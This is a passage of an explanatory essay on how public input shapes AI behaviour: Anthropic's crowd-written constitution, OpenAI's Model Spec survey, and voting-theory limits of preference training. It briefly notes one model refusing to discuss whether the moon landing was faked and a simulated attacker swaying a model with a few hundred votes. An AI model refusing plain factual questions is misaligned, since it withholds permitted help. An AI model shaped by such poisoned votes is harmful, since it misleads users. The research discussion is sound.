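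Polis looks for groups of people who tend to vote alike. It places everyone on a two-dimensional map, with similar voters close together, and divides the map into clusters. Here it found two, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to more than the number of participants.) The researchers then gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

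Multiplying the shares penalises a statement that one group dislikes, even if most people support it. The researchers included statements that scored at least 0.723. The three statements in this table are invented:

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score | Included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | Yes |
| Second | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
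| Third | 100% | 70% | 89% | 0.70 | No |

The third statement has more support than the second but fails, because almost a third of group B doesn't agree with it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring addresses this objection only for groups that the clustering finds. Suppose 50 people object to a statement because it would harm them, but vote with their groups on everything else. If everyone else agrees with the statement, it scores 0.87 and is included even when all 50 belong to the smaller group.

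Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 separate ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

### How the public's model behaved

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, with everything else the same. The two documents shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

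The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. There was only one model per constitution, so chance could explain some of this, but probably not why all nine differences went in the same direction.

People who compared the models in conversation found them about equally helpful. Anthropic's version scored 22 points higher on harmlessness on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, which means raters would prefer it about 53% of the time. The paper's text describes this as a small advantage for Anthropic's model, but its table labels the same scores "harmfulness", which would mean Anthropic's model was slightly more harmful.

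Some differences between the models' answers matched differences between their principles. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model declined to answer political opinion questions more often, so its answers resembled those of real Americans slightly less, by two or three percentage points across the political spectrum. People may want a chatbot to be impartial even if they aren't impartial themselves, so a model can follow the public's rules without sharing the public's opinions.

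Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model obeyed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows specific principles. The model's low bias on disability fits the public's emphasis on accessibility, but the relevant principle may not have caused it.

The researchers were also encouraged by how much people agreed. A typical statement split them about 87% to 12%. That may reflect the choice of statements more than the people's views. Almost everyone can support a respectful chatbot, but they may still disagree about whether a particular joke is disrespectful, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Selecting for consensus then removes many of the statements that do divide people, so the constitution will give the model little guidance when it faces questions on those subjects. The constitution also didn't rank its principles,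 so the model had to decide which to follow when two of them conflicted.

### OpenAI asks about cases

In 2025, OpenAI surveyed people to find out whether they agreed with its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, leaving an average of about 37 in each of the other countries. Participants could write in their own language but had to be able to read English.

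These participants each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer. They didn't propose rules or read the Spec. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by applying the Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The differences were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

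The 80% figure depends on how one model reads the Spec. OpenAI notes that the document leaves a lot open, and that the model had already learned from data about human preferences. That could have made it agree with people more than the text alone would justify.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a researcher read the feedback and suggested new wording. In the other, a language model proposed changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. The second method can handle far more feedback. But in one conversation, the researcher recognized that people would want the chatbot to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, and the second method missed this.

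The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, gives the outcome of three of them:

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, including content about a particular politician or party | Adopted |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting |
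| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI had done more work on safeguards |

There is a decent argument for both refusals, because participants judged single answers and nobody asked them to consider the effect of a campaign generating a million personalised messages. But that also means the survey can't show what they would have wanted after hearing about that risk. OpenAI didn't show them the final proposals either.

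OpenAI kept the final say. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose changes and that staff from several departments approve them.

Votes played a more mechanical role in Anthropic's project, where a formula used them to pick the winning statements. But the researchers chose the formula and the cut-off, removed some statements and rewrote others. Participants didn't get to vote on these decisions, or on whether Anthropic would use their constitution in a product.

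### Nine people and three answers

A company that gave the public the final say would still need a rule for combining people's wishes. Suppose nine people rank three ways a chatbot could respond to a question about a divisive political issue. It can give an opinion (A), set out both sides (B) or decline to answer (C). Five people choose the order A, B, C, and the other four choose B, C, A.

A wins the head-to-head votes, beating both B and C by five votes to four. Another method, the Borda count, has each person give two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last.

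| Answer | Points from the five | Points from the four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, give an opinion | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B, set out both sides | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| C, decline | 0 | 4 | 4 |

B now wins because nobody ranks it last. There is a case for either result, since a majority ranks A first but everyone can accept B.

Standard preference training makes this choice automatically. Suppose all nine people compare each pair of answers once, giving 27 comparisons. A gets 10 wins, B gets 13 and C gets 4, the same as their Borda points. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts the same number of wins for each answer as it actually got. In this model, an answer with more predicted wins must have a higher score, so B comes first.

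In this example, the best fit puts B's score about 0.5 above A's and A's about 1.0 above C's. The model therefore predicts that 62% of people prefer B to A, although only 44% do. It gets this comparison wrong because it gives each answer a single score. Everyone prefers B to C, which raises B's score, and some people prefer C to A, which lowers A's.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this match with the Borda count holds in general if the comparisons cover all pairs equally and the model can give every answer its own score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces versions of the result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked on the problem before Bradley and Terry. A real reward model only approximates the Borda count because it estimates scores for a vast number of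 possible answers from a few comparisons.

Small technical decisions can change the winner. If developers record only which answer the majority prefers in each pair, as many do, A wins both of its contests and comes first. Adding a reworded copy of an answer can have the same effect. Suppose the developers include a slightly clumsier version of A, which everybody ranks just below the original. With four answers, a first place is worth three points, and A now beats B by 19 to 17, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models routinely produce such near-copies, so the number of versions of an answer in the data may have little to do with what people want.

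Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that the Borda count, by favouring compromise, can rank bland answers above distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Picbreeder's creators had seen the same problem in earlier systems that let a crowd vote on pictures.

### What the votes leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects people's judgements but isn't available to the reward model "hidden context", such as a person's income or mood, or the instructions they received. If hidden context only adds random errors of the same kind to every answer, the Bradley-Terry model will usually still rank the answers by their average benefit, but it may not when people want different things.

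One example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. It can mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families, or use the space for other information. Most of its users are well off and vote for the other information, so training teaches it to mention the grant less.

Suppose 80 of 100 students are well off and would get 1 unit of benefit from essay tips and none from hearing about the grant. The other 20 would get 10 units from hearing about the grant and none from the tips. The tips win the vote by 80 to 20, but their average benefit is 0.8, compared with 2.0 for the grant. If the grant were worth 100 units to each of the poorer students, its average benefit would rise to 20, but the vote would not change. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit.

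Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions, measures this loss with distortion. Distortion is the average benefit of the best option divided by the average benefit of the option a voting rule picks, in the worst case consistent with the votes. The ratio is 2.5 in the first version of the grant example and 25 in the second.

One serious objection is that these units don't exist. Nobody can measure whether a grant means ten times as much to one student as essay tips mean to another, and if developers asked, people could exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Shelton had avoided the problem in his work on Cobot by giving everyone an equal vote. The reply is that a worst-case measure can identify which rule limits the damage whatever the true benefits are, so nobody needs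 to know them.

By that standard, according to Halpern and colleagues, the best guarantee comes from a method called Nash learning from human feedback. It looks for a policy whose answers people would choose at least half the time over those of any other policy, and it doesn't score individual answers. With the nine voters, this policy always gives an opinion, because a majority prefers A to each alternative. In the grant example, it always offers essay tips. Even a method with the best possible guarantee can't supply information missing from the votes, so a developer who cares about the poorer students has to learn about them some other way, such as by asking how each answer would change their lives.

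Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest at least detecting where people disagree. Their reward models estimate a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score. They tested this on data in which half of the judgements were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. One of the new models did so on 13.4% when it scored each answer by the low end of its range. It was slightly less accurate at recognising helpful answers, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The test covered only reward models choosing between two answers, and a chatbot trained on them might behave differently.

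### Choosing the rule in the open

Since preference training already contains a voting rule, developers could choose that rule deliberately. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They expect a deliberate choice to make AI systems fairer, more accurate on questions of fact and more widely accepted. They also want developers to use social choice research when selecting participants. A company could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives. Some of those affected, such as small children and animals, would need someone to speak for them.

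The trouble is that social choice theory doesn't say which rule to use. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options A, B, C, another four rank them A, C, B, nine choose B, C, A, four choose C, A, B and two choose C, B, A. Three respectable rules pick three different winners:

| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Adds up points for each place in the rankings | C |
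| Instant run-off | Removes the option with the fewest first places, then counts again | A |
| Ranked pairs | Compares options two at a time and, if the results form a circle, drops the narrowest one | B |

The circle arises because one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. A model trained with Nash learning would vary its answers, giving A about 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. Conitzer and colleagues think some variation may even be fair on a controversial question, because any single answer will leave something out.

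A better rule won't remove the difficulty. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow listed some modest requirements for combining rankings. The rule should work for any set of rankings and always produce a consistent order. If everyone prefers A to B, the group should too. The group's choice between A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only rule that meets all of these requirements is one that always copies the same person's ranking. The Borda count fails the last requirement, which is why adding a reworded copy of A could change the result between A and B.

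Voting on principles one at a time can also produce contradictions. Suppose a chatbot should explain how a lock works only if the information is already public and the user seems harmless. Ana thinks both conditions are met. Ben thinks the information is public but the user doesn't seem harmless, and Carla thinks the reverse. A majority agrees that each condition is met, so the chatbot should answer. But Ben and Carla, also a majority, think it shouldn't.

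A fair objection is that social choice theory only moves the argument from what the chatbot should do to which rule should decide. Conitzer and colleagues reply that the theory also provides tools for spotting and handling such problems. A simpler reply, which I find more convincing, is that developers can't avoid choosing a rule. If they don't pick one deliberately, their software will use something close to the Borda count, and the people affected won't know that anyone made a choice.

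### People who vote tactically

Once people know the rule for combining their preferences, they can exploit it. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that under the Borda count, people may get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

In the nine-voter example, the five who want the chatbot to give an opinion (A) could pretend to like "set out both sides" (B) least, voting for C when the system shows them B and C. The totals would then be 10 for A, 8 for B and 9 for C, so A would win. If the other four expect this, they could pretend that C is their first choice, because they would rather the chatbot declined than gave an opinion. C would then win with 13 points, even though all nine voters prefer B to C.

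People who join a public process to shape an AI system care about the outcome, and organised groups can share a plan, so both have a reason or a way to do this. It's reasonable to doubt that paid judges or ordinary users do it much, since a paid judge has little reason to care about the outcome and an ordinary user doesn't know how others are voting or what one vote will do. But in the study by Hillel and colleagues, a simulated attacker needed only a few hundred votes on a narrow topic to change a model's answers.

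Changing the rule helps only in some cases. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved that if any of three or more options can win, every rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings will sometimes reward dishonesty, unless one person decides everything. When the options lie along a line, as answer lengths do, using the middle value gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. Suppose five people want answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 words. The average is 400. If the last person claims to want 2,000, the average rises to 600, but the middle value stays at 300. This doesn't work for most questions about values, because the options have no natural order.

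### Several models in place of one

The nine voters wouldn't need to agree if the five could have a chatbot that gives opinions and the four could have one that sets out both sides. Cobot's separate policies for each user also avoided the need for agreement. OpenAI already offers custom personalities, and its 2025 survey report suggests the company could one day define several sets of default behaviour, each reflecting a different outlook.

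This works well for tone or length, which mostly affect the person who chooses them, but less well when an answer affects someone else. For example, if a campaigner picks a setting that makes the AI write political messages aimed at lonely pensioners, the pensioners have no say in that choice.

The usual answer to conflicting preferences is to let people choose within common limits. OpenAI's Model Spec does this with hard rules that nobody can override and defaults that users can change. But the public then has to agree on the limits, and that question is hardest to avoid for political, sexual and graphic content, where OpenAI's participants differed most from the Spec. Someone also has to choose the defaults for people who never open the settings, and OpenAI itself describes a model's defaults as powerful.

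### Principles that people can read

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution's written principles much more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters. If a sentence in the Model Spec is objectionable, a critic can quote it and propose another. Nobody can do that with the numbers inside a reward model, even if the company publishes every rating used to train it. OpenAI says that a written rule also helps people tell whether a chatbot's odd behaviour is a mistake or a policy.

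But a model still has to interpret the principles that the public writes. The public's constitution told the model to be as unbiased and objective as possible. The model applied this by explaining the evidence for the moon landing and declining to take sides in politics. Someone else could think that an unbiased chatbot should give both sides of the moon landing, or that it should answer political questions whenever the evidence is good. The people who voted for objectivity may have had any of these interpretations in mind. In Constitutional AI, a language model chooses between them thousands of times during training, and no participant sees those choices.

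Changing the model that interprets the principles can change what they mean in practice. OpenAI cites a line from its Spec, that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", and says that different readings of it could lead to different rankings of the same answers. A company could therefore change the effect of a public constitution without rewording it, by having a newer model interpret it.

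More specific rules leave less room for this. *C3AI* describes earlier research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to make a model fairly harmless, while specific ones gave better control over details. OpenAI writes that "Be honest" is a good value but doesn't settle every case, so the Spec also deals with conflicts between its rules. When honesty conflicts with warmth, for example, the chatbot should be polite but shouldn't tell white lies. The Spec illustrates rules like this with short sample answers, some acceptable and some not, so a reader who thinks white lies are sometimes kind can at least see which rule they disagree with.

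People can vote on 30 short statements in one sitting, but few will study a long document full of exceptions and examples. Rating specific cases avoids this problem because people only have to judge one case at a time. Ratings also reveal disagreements that general wording hides, which is why OpenAI used them in its survey. Someone then has to infer the rule behind the ratings, and OpenAI concedes that this is "not an exact science".

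Huang and colleagues suggest letting participants both discuss principles and judge particular cases, with examples of a model's behaviour to look at. OpenAI likewise says that the only way to be sure of a proposed rule is to ask people about both the rule and its effect on the model, which it hadn't done for its 2025 changes. Huang and colleagues had paid raters from another company try the public's model, but they didn't ask the Americans who had voted on its principles whether it behaved as they had intended.
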